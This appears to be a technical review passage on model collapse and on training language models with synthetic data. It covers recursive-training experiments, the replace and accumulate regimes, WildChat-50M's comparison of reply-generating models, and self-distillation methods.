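Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for the same loss of variety in text. They used OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, for three tasks: summarising news articles, completing abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from prompts posted on Reddit. They trained the first model on human examples. For each of the next five, they started again from the original OPT-350M and trained it on the previous model's answers to the same prompts.

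The team measured three kinds of variety. Lexical variety is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct in samples of fixed length. Syntactic variety is the average distance between grammar trees, which a program builds for each sentence. Semantic variety is the average distance between sentence embeddings. All three scales run from 0 to 100, but scores on different scales are not comparable.

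| Task | Variety | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Lexical | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Lexical | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Lexical | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
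| | Semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Wording became much more uniform, as did grammar in two of the tasks, while meaning changed little. But the sentences fit together less well, so stable semantic scores don't mean the stories were still good.

Much of the loss in lexical variety came before any model was trained on another model's text. The first model trained only on human stories, yet its own stories scored 26.4 points lower than the human ones. The next five generations lost only 5.6 points more. A curator who collects replies from one model, even just once, may therefore already lose a good deal of variety.

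Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks lose variety fastest. Their syntactic scores support this, but news summaries lost 19.3 points of lexical variety between the first and sixth models, far more than stories did. The tasks also differed in more than creativity, because the team used settings that made the models nearly always choose the most likely word for summaries but allowed much more randomness for stories.

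Human authors in this field often link to their code or data, and one published example shows this habit reinforcing itself over successive models. The first model's abstract for a machine translation paper has no links, the third model's has three, and the fifth model's has five, interspersed with announcements about licences and leaderboards.

For stories, Guo's team also added human examples that no earlier model had been trained on, but these made up about a fifth of each training set and barely slowed the loss of variety. A smaller human share had nearly prevented the damage in the Wikipedia experiment, but that experiment measured perplexity on human text, and a model can remain good at predicting what people write while its own writing becomes more uniform. When Guo's team instead discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that a grammar classifier rated lowest, variety fell faster, presumably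 because the classifier rated ordinary sentences higher.

### Differences from a chatbot loop

None of these experiments used conversations. Guo's story task comes closest, since a person wrote each prompt and a model wrote the response, but the person never got a second turn to object. The team considered using ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations uploaded by users, but rejected it for copyright reasons.

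Both language experiments also reused the same prompts in every generation. Real users keep bringing up new subjects, which could elicit knowledge from pre-training that a fixed set of prompts never would. New user turns would do less to preserve style, because the model would still write all the replies.

In the main versions of both experiments, every output went into the next training set, whereas people are selective about what they post. Yarin Gal, one of Shumailov's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that users weed out false or senseless text first, which improves the data. Such selection would probably have removed the text about jackrabbits. But Guo's classifier results and the image experiments suggest that selection can also speed up the loss of variety.

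The models were also tiny: OPT-125m has one sixty-fourth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. Larger models make fewer of the errors that come from limited capacity, so these experiments probably overstate how quickly quality would fall today. They are less likely to overstate the loss of variety, because a low temperature or a strict filter narrows the output of a model of any size.

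Each experiment also followed a single line of models, whereas *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considers models that learn from one another. Many chatbots learn this way because their developers fine-tune them on replies from a competitor's system. Shumailov expects large companies to notice and fix any drift before it reaches their users. In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, he says the people at risk are individuals building models on a smaller scale.

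## Keeping the human data

The main version of the Wikipedia loop used the "replace" regime, so the human articles were no longer used after the first round. Under the alternative, "accumulate", each new batch of synthetic data is added to all the earlier data, including the original text. Whether a model's average error keeps growing depends largely on which regime is used.

### The same loop with and without the original data

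Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two regimes in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In the replace runs, the next model trained only on that collection. In the accumulate runs, it trained on TinyStories plus every synthetic collection so far, so the original stories made up a quarter of the fourth model's training data.

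The table shows the average loss per token on original stories kept out of training. Lower is better, and a dash means the team gives no figure.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
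| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Ten rounds of replacement raised the smallest model's perplexity from about 6 to about 18. At the low temperature it reached about 19,000, meaning the model assigned ordinary stories almost no probability. By the eighth round of replacement, the largest model was writing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the team kept the original stories, the low temperature did no visible damage over four rounds.

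The accumulate runs had an advantage because their training sets grew and their models trained for longer. To test how much this mattered, the team ran another series in which the training sets grew just as fast but came entirely from the latest model. The fourth model in that series had a loss of 2.18, against 2.39 for plain replacement and 1.74 for accumulation. The extra data therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, and keeping the older data accounts for the rest. The slight improvement under accumulation, from 1.82 to 1.74, probably reflects the longer training.

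GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the original data in the loop, not human data in particular. Unusual content is also much rarer in stories for small children than in real conversation, so there was less variety to lose.

The team ran the same comparison on models that generate molecules and models that generate faces. For molecules, accumulation kept the error roughly constant. For faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce a photograph of someone wearing glasses, but it rarely generated them unprompted. A chatbot could similarly continue a user's poem well but almost never offer one, and its average loss on human text would hardly show the problem.

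### Why the error stops growing

Gerstgrasser's team also worked out the two regimes exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each original example gives the right answer plus random noise of variance σ², and each round has T examples. Because of the noise, the first fit misses the true weights slightly, with an expected squared error of

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

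The fitted model then answers the same T questions, with fresh noise added, and its answers form the next batch.

Under replacement, each fit lands on the previous weights plus a new random miss. If ŵₙ stands for the weights after n fits and εₙ for the new miss, then ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + εₙ. Under accumulation, the fit to all n batches equals the average of the separate fits to each batch. The previous model was already the average over n−1 batches, and the new batch on its own would give ŵₙ₋₁ + εₙ. Averaging them all gives

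$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_n}{n}$$

so each new miss counts for less than the one before. Independent misses add up in squares, which leads to

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = E_1 \times n, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1 \times \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < E_1 \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

After ten fits, replacement has multiplied the error by 10, while accumulation has multiplied it by about 1.55. After 100 fits, the factors are 100 and 1.63, and the original examples make up only 1% of the accumulated training set. The factor for accumulation never exceeds about 1.645, however many fits follow. With accumulation, the human share can therefore shrink towards zero without the error growing past a fixed limit.

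More data alone doesn't have this effect. If the nth model trains on nT examples that all come from its immediate predecessor, the error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which reaches a factor of 2.93 after ten fits and has no upper limit.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), by two of the same researchers, Apratim Dey and David Donoho, examines how widely the ceiling applies. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) extends results about averages to almost every individual run. In both regression and fitting bell curves, the loop collapses unless the data grow fast enough or the loop keeps them.

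All this assumes that each batch's errors are random, but a chatbot's settings can push every batch in the same direction. Suppose each synthetic batch shifts the weights by the same amount b. The accumulate recursion then adds b/n in round n, and the total never levels off. After ten fits it is about 1.9b, compared with 9b under replacement. Keeping the original data greatly slows a systematic bias but doesn't stop it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that loops that avoid collapse by enlarging their training sets have to enlarge them faster when the estimates are biased.

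### A fixed training budget

Training every model on all the data collected so far soon takes a lot of compute. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a third regime, in which all data stay in a growing pool but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. If every round adds a batch the same size as the sample, an original example has a one in ten chance of appearing in the tenth training set and a one in a hundred chance in the hundredth. But it stays in the pool, so a rare kind of reply missing from one training set can appear in a later one.

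They tried this on five problems, including bell curves, regression, TinyStories and the fine-tuning of chat models. The loss was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. Under replacement it typically kept rising, but here it usually levelled off. When Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had proved that it must level off.

For the bell curve whose variance shrank towards zero under replacement, Kazdan's team proved what full accumulation does. With M numbers per round, the average variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

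$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{M})}{\pi/\sqrt{M}}$$

That is 84% for ten numbers per round and 98% for 100.

The fine-tuning experiment is the closest of these to a chatbot loop. The team fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,500 examples from Nvidia for training assistants. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the model in the Wikipedia experiment. Loss on the original data rose steadily over ten rounds of replacement and stayed stable under accumulation, so the contrast isn't limited to tiny models. But language models wrote most of the replies in HelpSteer2. As with TinyStories, "real" data here means original data, and the experiment doesn't compare human replies with machine ones.

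### The amount of original data or its share

A curator with a fixed set of human replies can still choose how much synthetic text to add. Kazdan's team tested the effect of this choice by fine-tuning the smallest Gemma 2 model on HelpSteer2 and having it write 100,000 replies, of which 55,000 were short enough to use. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 original examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones.

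Both the number and the share of original examples mattered. Taken separately, the number accounted for 59% of the variation in the final loss and the share for 34%, but these figures overlap and can't be added. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, a small synthetic supplement lowered the loss, and the best supplement was about 1,000 examples. With more than 1,024, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. Some training sets with only original data beat mixed sets containing ten times as many original examples.

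The threshold of 1,024 comes from one model and one dataset, so it may not hold for others. The model that wrote the synthetic replies had also apparently learned from all of HelpSteer2, so even in the mixtures with 128 original examples, its replies carried information from thousands of others. A curator with only 128 examples wouldn't have that information. The test also measured how closely the output resembled HelpSteer2 rather than how much it helped users.

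### When more data stops helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows, which sounds like the opposite of what Gerstgrasser's team concluded.

Their theory also uses linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share p₂ of the n examples comes from a synthetic source whose weights differ from the true ones, and c² is the average squared gap between that source's answers and the right ones. When n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error is roughly

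$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\,c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, because the fitted model ends up at a weighted average of the two sources. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the model's answers are off by a tenth of the gap between them, and the squared error can't fall below a hundredth of c² however large the training set becomes. Dohmatob's team call this floor strong model collapse.

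The lower the floor, the larger the training set must be before it matters. Suppose there are 100 inputs, and σ² and c² both equal 1. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error from noise falls to that level at 10,000 examples. With 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and the error doesn't fall that low until a million examples. The 1% figure in the paper's abstract is correct, but many projects would never reach the limit it describes.

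In this theory, "synthetic" covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so even human replies to the wrong kinds of question would produce a floor. Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if the weight goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

The formula also shows why Kazdan's team could see synthetic data help in one case and harm in another. With ten inputs, σ² of 1 and c² of 0.1, the error from 100 original examples is 0.10. Adding 100 synthetic examples lowers it to 0.075, because noise falls by more than the bias adds, but adding 1,000 instead brings it back up to 0.092. With 10,000 original examples, noise is already low, so adding 1,000 synthetic ones raises the error from 0.0010 to 0.0017.

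Dohmatob's team trained GPT-2 models on short stories mixed with imitations by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement that came from more training text. The team expected the improvement to then level off, which happened in experiments with handwritten digits but not clearly in the language experiments. Synthetic data can also harm larger models more. Among models trained only on synthetic stories, the larger ones did better on smaller training sets, but the smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion tokens.

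*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tests these predictions in much larger training runs, again with one round of synthetic data. Mixing natural text with machine-rephrased text made the loss fall considerably faster. Mixing in textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often did harm, especially when the training budget was small. A rephrased page stays close to a human original, so its c² is presumably low. These results suggest that the theory includes the right factors, but that its warning about "even the smallest fraction" is of little use for predicting the effect of good synthetic data at practical scales.

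### How both results can be true

Gerstgrasser's team fixed the amount of original data and asked whether error grows without limit over successive generations. Dohmatob's team fixed the share of synthetic data and asked whether a larger training set still reduces error. Error can stay bounded over the generations even if a larger training set doesn't reduce it.

By Gerstgrasser's formula, with ten inputs and a noise variance of 1, a first model trained on 111 original examples has an error of 0.100. After nine synthetic batches, the training set has grown to 1,110 examples and the latest model's error is 0.155. The error will never go much higher, so by the team's definition the loop hasn't collapsed. But if all 1,110 examples had been original, the error would have been about 0.009.

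If a company fine-tunes each chatbot on old data plus new machine-written replies, keeping the old data is good protection against the chatbots' output degrading into nonsense, but it doesn't ensure that the new replies are worth training on.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that researchers had used "model collapse" for any of the following:

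- Error on real data rises to a catastrophic level.
- Error on real data rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
- Error grows without limit over the generations.
- Variance shrinks towards zero.
- The relationship between the amount of data and the error changes for the worse.
- Distinct clusters in the real data vanish or blend together.
- The tail of the real data disappears.
- The model starts producing things that have no basis in the real data.

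In the image loop where Alemohammad's team kept the original photographs, the face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Researchers disagree about whether this was collapse because they define the term differently. Alemohammad's team counted any increase in error, whereas Gerstgrasser's team counted only unlimited growth.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the alarming results come from unrealistic experiments. In practice, developers keep human text, add synthetic text to it, and train each new model on more data that is better filtered. Under those conditions, the researchers forecast that average error will neither jump catastrophically nor grow without limit. They expect some rare data and some whole clusters to disappear, but can't say how many or how fast. They also think synthetic data may change how much models gain from additional data.

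They also argue that collapse would be very slow. In a loop that only copies frequencies, the expected number of rounds before a single item takes over completely is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. The argument is sound for total collapse, but rare items disappear much sooner. In the earlier example of one poem per 1,000 replies, poems had a 53% chance of disappearing within two rounds.

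The position paper isn't a neutral survey, because Schaeffer and Kazdan also led or co-led the studies it relies on most. The best reply to it concerns its scope. Its conditions describe pre-training on web text, and the paper acknowledges that other settings may matter. Replacing old data is quite realistic in fine-tuning. A small team does this when it trains each chatbot only on its predecessor's replies, and it may be working with 10,000 examples.

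The reassurance also covers little beyond average error. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no work connecting the other kinds of collapse to whether data accumulate. Glasses disappeared from the face generator's output even though its team kept every original photograph, and variety in Guo's stories kept falling when human examples made up a fifth of each training set. The paper's proof about average error therefore doesn't rule out chatbots that all sound alike.

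### One outside data point in every round

In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) made a much more reassuring claim, that one data point from the outside world is enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". The result comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author.

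The paper is about exponential families, a class of probability distributions in which the averages of a few chosen quantities determine the whole distribution. A biased coin is one example, since its average number of heads describes it completely. Another is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of messages that arrive in an hour.

In each round of the loop, the current model generates M data points, m more come from outside, and the next model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes all of these points most probable. When m is zero, the model's defining averages drift at random, with no tendency to return. If those averages have upper and lower limits, the drift ends only when every data point gives the same value. For example, a model of a coin ends up producing all heads or all tails. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that such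 a loop always collapses.

Outside data pull the model back towards their source. If the loop receives m outside points in every round and M is large, the model's parameters θ don't run off to an extreme. They keep moving, and the time they spend near each value follows the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where D measures how badly a model with parameters θ describes the outside source q. M doesn't appear in the formula. One outside point per round can therefore be enough even if the model generates a million others, which is the surprising part of the result.

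The claim is much narrower than the headlines suggest, because the loop needs an outside point in every round, indefinitely. A single human example at the start would not prevent collapse. A model can also avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. Suppose the outside source is a Poisson distribution with an average of 10. With one outside point per round, the formula implies that the model's estimate varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. That is no better than averaging two human observations, however much synthetic data the loop produces. With 100 outside points per round, the standard deviation falls to about 0.22.

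This correction is also slow. Each round closes only about m/M of the gap between the model and the outside source, so with one human example among 10,000 synthetic ones, correcting an error takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, while real chatbots go through only a few.

Outside data doesn't prevent collapse "in all cases", even for exponential families. Jangjoo and colleagues write that it "may" do so, depending on the model and the source, and the formula applies only if its probabilities can add up to 1. If an outside coin always lands heads, for example, its results can't stop a model from ending up with all heads. They make a similar point about regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme parameter values. It prevents collapse in some models, but one such penalty fails for the Poisson distribution, where the average still sinks to zero without outside data.

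It is not yet known whether these results apply to language models. The published work includes evidence of similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and the researchers hope to test larger networks. In *Lost in Retraining*, an article from Marsili's research institute, Foffano points out that the models in the proof differ from realistic neural networks.

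Outside data can also be synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's output. In this theory, a model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to a model with no stable source of information. A model that trains entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text learns only from stable sources.

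## WildChat-50M: the same user messages answered by more than fifty models

A developer who keeps the human messages in a dialogue dataset still has to choose a model to write the replies. In *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) measured how much that choice matters by having dozens of models answer the user messages from WildChat and comparing chatbots trained on different models' replies.

### Who wrote the user messages

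Zhao and colleagues gathered WildChat between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free access to two chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users needed no account, but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm a second message before chatting. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in about three quarters of the conversations, and about 41% of all conversations have more than one exchange.

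The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%). About half of the exchanges (53%) were in English. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for writing help and 7% with one about code. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10% of user turns as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

A few heavy users account for much of this. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, classified 34% of the English conversations as requests for fiction, but 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those requests. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share dropped to 7%. In more than 30 conversations, one person returned to the same story about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. A random sample of WildChat therefore leans heavily towards what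 a few people like, and a million conversations contain fewer than a million distinct requests.

Gupta and colleagues also warn that these users don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. People who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are probably more technical than average, and the lack of a login may have attracted people who wanted explicit content or lived where ChatGPT was banned.

The original conversations are usable training data even without further selection. Zhao's team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the first few months of WildChat and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies in short conversations out of 10. The model scored 6.35, slightly above Meta's chat version of Llama-2 (6.26) but well below GPT-3.5 (7.94), which had written most of the replies in its training data.

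### 54 sets of replies

Feuer and Hegde kept the user turns and replaced the replies with ones from 54 models. The models had 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, and nearly all were open models released between July 2023 and November 2024. Each model took part in more than a million conversations. The work used about 10,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

Giving every generating model the same user messages makes the comparison fair. As in Jin's study, though, the follow-up messages were written in response to ChatGPT and may not fit another model's replies. This mismatch can affect every generating model, so it shouldn't favour any of them much.

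For the main experiment, the researchers started with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no chat training. They fine-tuned several copies, each on 250,000 conversations with replies from a different model. The table shows three of the nine tests they ran. The AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of the trained model's answers that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred to a reference answer, corrected for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and MMLU-Pro consists of hard exam questions.

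| Model that wrote the replies | Parameters (billions) | AlpacaEval (%) | IFEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 52 | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ | 104 | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

With the same user messages, training on the best model's replies gave a chatbot three times the AlpacaEval win rate that training on the worst model's replies did. A model's size was a poor guide to how well its replies worked as training data. The largest model's replies produced the lowest AlpacaEval win rate, and an 8-billion-parameter model's replies produced the best results on both of the other tests in the table. Scores on exam questions hardly changed, so the choice of generating model mostly affected how the chatbot answered rather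 than what it knew.

The generating models also had different limits on conversation length, from 2,048 to 20,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest limit, which might have explained its lead. But when Feuer and Hegde cut its replies to fit the limit they had used for Llama-3.3-70B, the average score over nine benchmarks rose slightly, from 0.400 to 0.404.

### More conversations or better replies

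The researchers also trained models on 100,000 and 500,000 conversations, using four sets of replies. Average scores generally rose with the amount of data, but with ChatGPT's original replies the improvement tapered off early. Dohmatob's theory predicts a similar pattern, in which extra examples from a flawed source eventually stop reducing the error. Feuer and Hegde didn't test whether this explains the tapering.

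Doubling the data from 250,000 to 500,000 conversations changed AlpacaEval scores much less than the choice of generating model, where the gap between best and worst was 28 points. With the doubled data, the score rose by 2.5 points for replies from Llama-3.3-70B, 2.3 for Qwen2-7B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, and fell by 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Combining replies from two models gave results between those of each model alone.

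Feuer and Hegde then built a training mixture called Re-Wild. It contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with replies from Qwen2.5-72B, 99,800 questions from the training set of the exam benchmark MMLU, and 20,000 algebra problems from Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama-3.1-8B trained on Re-Wild averaged higher on the nine benchmarks than the same model trained on Tulu 3's own mixture, which is about two and a half times as large. It also did better than versions trained on other public datasets, including the entirely synthetic UltraChat.

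This comparison favours Re-Wild somewhat. The researchers picked Qwen2.5-72B because models trained on its replies had done well on these benchmarks, then used the same benchmarks to judge the mixture. In addition, more than a quarter of Re-Wild consists of exam questions included to raise knowledge scores. Re-Wild is good evidence that a small mixture can do well on known tests, but the comparison between the models that generated the replies is better evidence about the replies themselves.

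### What a model inherits from the one it imitates

To see whether formatting passes from one model to another, Feuer and Hegde collected 80 replies to MT-Bench questions from each of four models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, had generated training replies, and the other two were versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on those replies. They counted ten features of the MT-Bench replies, three of which appear here.

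| Model | Bold passages | Bulleted lists | Third-level headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 741 | 230 | 135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on its replies | 808 | 260 | 149 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 406 | 116 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on its replies | 331 | 109 | 32 |

The two trained models began with identical weights and saw the same kinds of user messages, yet one used more than twice as much bold type as the other. The ratio of each trained model's count to its generating model's count, averaged over all ten features, was 1.05 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama. (The paper's text swaps these figures, but its counts fit this order.) The average ratio between the two trained models was 2.61, which overstates the difference because fourth-level headings appeared 33 times in one set and 3 times in the other. Without that feature, the average is about 1.7.

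The model trained on Qwen's replies used 9% more bold type than Qwen, and the model trained on replies from Llama-3.3-70B used 18% less than Llama. So these counts are not evidence that imitation consistently exaggerates a style. But Feuer and Hegde tested only one generation. They didn't train another model on the trained models' replies to see whether such differences would grow, and they didn't measure how varied the trained models' wording was.

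Strengths on benchmarks passed to the trained models much less reliably. On six benchmarks, the researchers checked whether the better of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B also produced the better model when its replies were used for training. It did on three of the six, as expected by chance. But six benchmarks is a very small sample. Even if strengths passed on 80% of the time, about one test in ten would show three or fewer matches.

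The two large models are essentially tied on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, but the models trained on their replies scored 41.0% and 24.9%. Feuer and Hegde attribute this gap to judge models rewarding several things at once, including thoroughness, clear structure, tone and accuracy. A small model can copy a large one's structure and tone without acquiring its knowledge, and so score well with a judge that rewards that style.

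The MT-Bench comparisons partly support this. The judge preferred the Qwen-trained model's reply to the Llama-trained model's in 40% of cases and the reverse in 22.5%, with the rest ties. When the two large models were compared with each other, the split was much closer, 25% to 21%. In explaining its scores, the judge used words like "comprehensive" and "detailed" more often for the Qwen-trained model, and "lacks" and "misleading" more often for the Llama-trained one. But style was not the only factor. Llama-3.3-70B itself beat the Qwen-trained model. In five cases, its reply won where the small Llama-trained model's had lost, and the judge cited accuracy as a key reason in four of them.

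A curator who chooses a generating model by its score with a judge is therefore also choosing a style. If many curators use the same judges, their chatbots may start to sound alike, even if none of them has trained on its own output.

### How similar the replies already are

Feuer and Hegde also argue that different models answer the same message in surprisingly similar ways. They took 500 replies from each of about 25 models and compared them with replies from four other models. One of their measures, ROUGE-1, scores the overlap in single words from 0 to 1. For example, "It is blue" and "It is red" share two of their three words, so they score 0.67. The models' average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. On a stricter measure, which counts only words that appear in the same order, the range was 0.08 to 0.23.

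Feuer and Hegde conclude from this that language models are much more regular and predictable than people. The figures alone can't show that, because the researchers had no human answers to the same messages. Two people who each wrote a long answer to the same question would also share words like "the" and many of the words in the question. Feuer and Hegde cite older research in which people summarising the same text wrote quite different summaries, but summarising is a different task, and the paper gives no human scores on the same scale.

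Two versions of Mistral-7B that differed in the final stage of their training scored 0.19 and 0.33, a gap that covers most of the range, so a model's originality depends a good deal on that stage. Larger models tended to be more similar to the others, although the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored lower than the 9-billion one. Qwen2.5-72B, the most successful source of replies, was among the most typical at 0.34.

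### Replies from the model's own family

Feuer and Hegde next tested whether a model learns better from the replies of a closely related model. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on replies from the chat version of each.

| Base model | Replies from | AlpacaEval (%) | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B chat version | 21.1 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B chat version | 17.3 | 0.35 |
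| Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B chat version | 15.9 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-7B chat version | 27.1 | 0.43 |

Each base model did better when trained on replies from its own family, though the effect was clear for Qwen and barely visible for Llama. If one chat version had written better replies, both base models should have benefited most from that version's replies, so the result is good evidence that training on replies from the same family helps. Feuer and Hegde describe their test as limited in scope because it covers only two base models.

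Replies from a strong model in another family can outweigh the advantage of training on replies from the same family. Llama-3.1-8B got its best AlpacaEval score when trained on replies from Qwen2.5-72B, well above the 24.9% it got with replies from Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model in its own family. In the runs with 500,000 conversations, its overall average was 0.37 both with replies from Qwen2.5-72B and with replies from Llama's own 8-billion-parameter chat version.

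The advantage likely arises because a model already assigns fairly high probabilities to the wording of a closely related model. Training on such replies changes its weights less than training on an unfamiliar style and preserves more of its earlier abilities. The earlier finding that Mistral-7B learned better from human answers rewritten in its own style is consistent with this explanation.

### Learning from answers in one's own words

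In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output or word probabilities, usually with a correct answer as a guide. The aim is to prevent forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on something new.

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat each training question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own version of the answer. For maths problems, they kept the rewrite only if it reached the same final answer. They then trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewrites.

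The difference was large on Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks. The model started with an AlpacaEval win rate of 66.0%. Training on Dolly's human answers cut this to 22.1%, while training on the rewrites left it at 61.6%. Part of that gap is probably style, because judges tend to favour the fuller answers that chatbots write. But the model also became easier to misuse. When the team added text designed to get round its safety training, the share of safe replies dropped from 88.9% to 26.5% after training on the human answers, and to 72.7% after training on the rewrites. The model could still learn new skills from rewritten data. It solved 34.4% of test problems after training on rewritten solutions to school maths problems, and 31.9% after training on the originals.

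Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train a model on its own replies instead of a fixed set of rewrites. The model sees only the question when it replies, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of a teacher, a second copy of the model that has also seen an expert's answer. Kleine Buening's team uses a similar method, but with the user's complaint in place of the expert's answer.

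After ordinary fine-tuning on a task that involved calling software tools, the model's word probabilities were about twice as far from their starting point as the teacher's were (1.26 against 0.68 on a standard measure of divergence). With self-distillation, the model learned three skills in a row without losing the earlier ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning it got worse at each skill once it moved on to the next. Self-distillation takes about four times as long to run.

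It also had an unwanted side effect. The teacher was given an expert answer or a passage of text, and sometimes began its replies with phrases such as "Based on the text...". The trained model learned to use these openings even when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed them by ignoring the first few tokens of each reply in training, which they admit is only a workaround.

In later tests, the method protected old abilities better than it taught new ones. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tried it on four models and four tasks, and every model learned less on average than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B did especially badly on tool use. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from 52.6% to 66.0%, while self-distillation lowered it from 52.6% to 35.1%. The team argues that when a model knows little about a subject, its own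 attempts are often wrong, so even a well-informed teacher gives confusing feedback on them.

Their alternative keeps the reference answer as the training text. At each position, the model learns the teacher's probabilities for all possible next words instead of treating the reference answer's word as the only right one. On average, this beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks for all four models, and it preserved slightly more general ability after training on tool use. For partially synthetic data, it offers a way to keep the content of human replies without forcing the model to copy every word.

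The teacher in this method is a slowly updated average of the model being trained, so the training contains a small feedback loop. Training was stable when the teacher moved up to 5% of the way towards the model at each step, but it collapsed when the teacher followed the model too closely.

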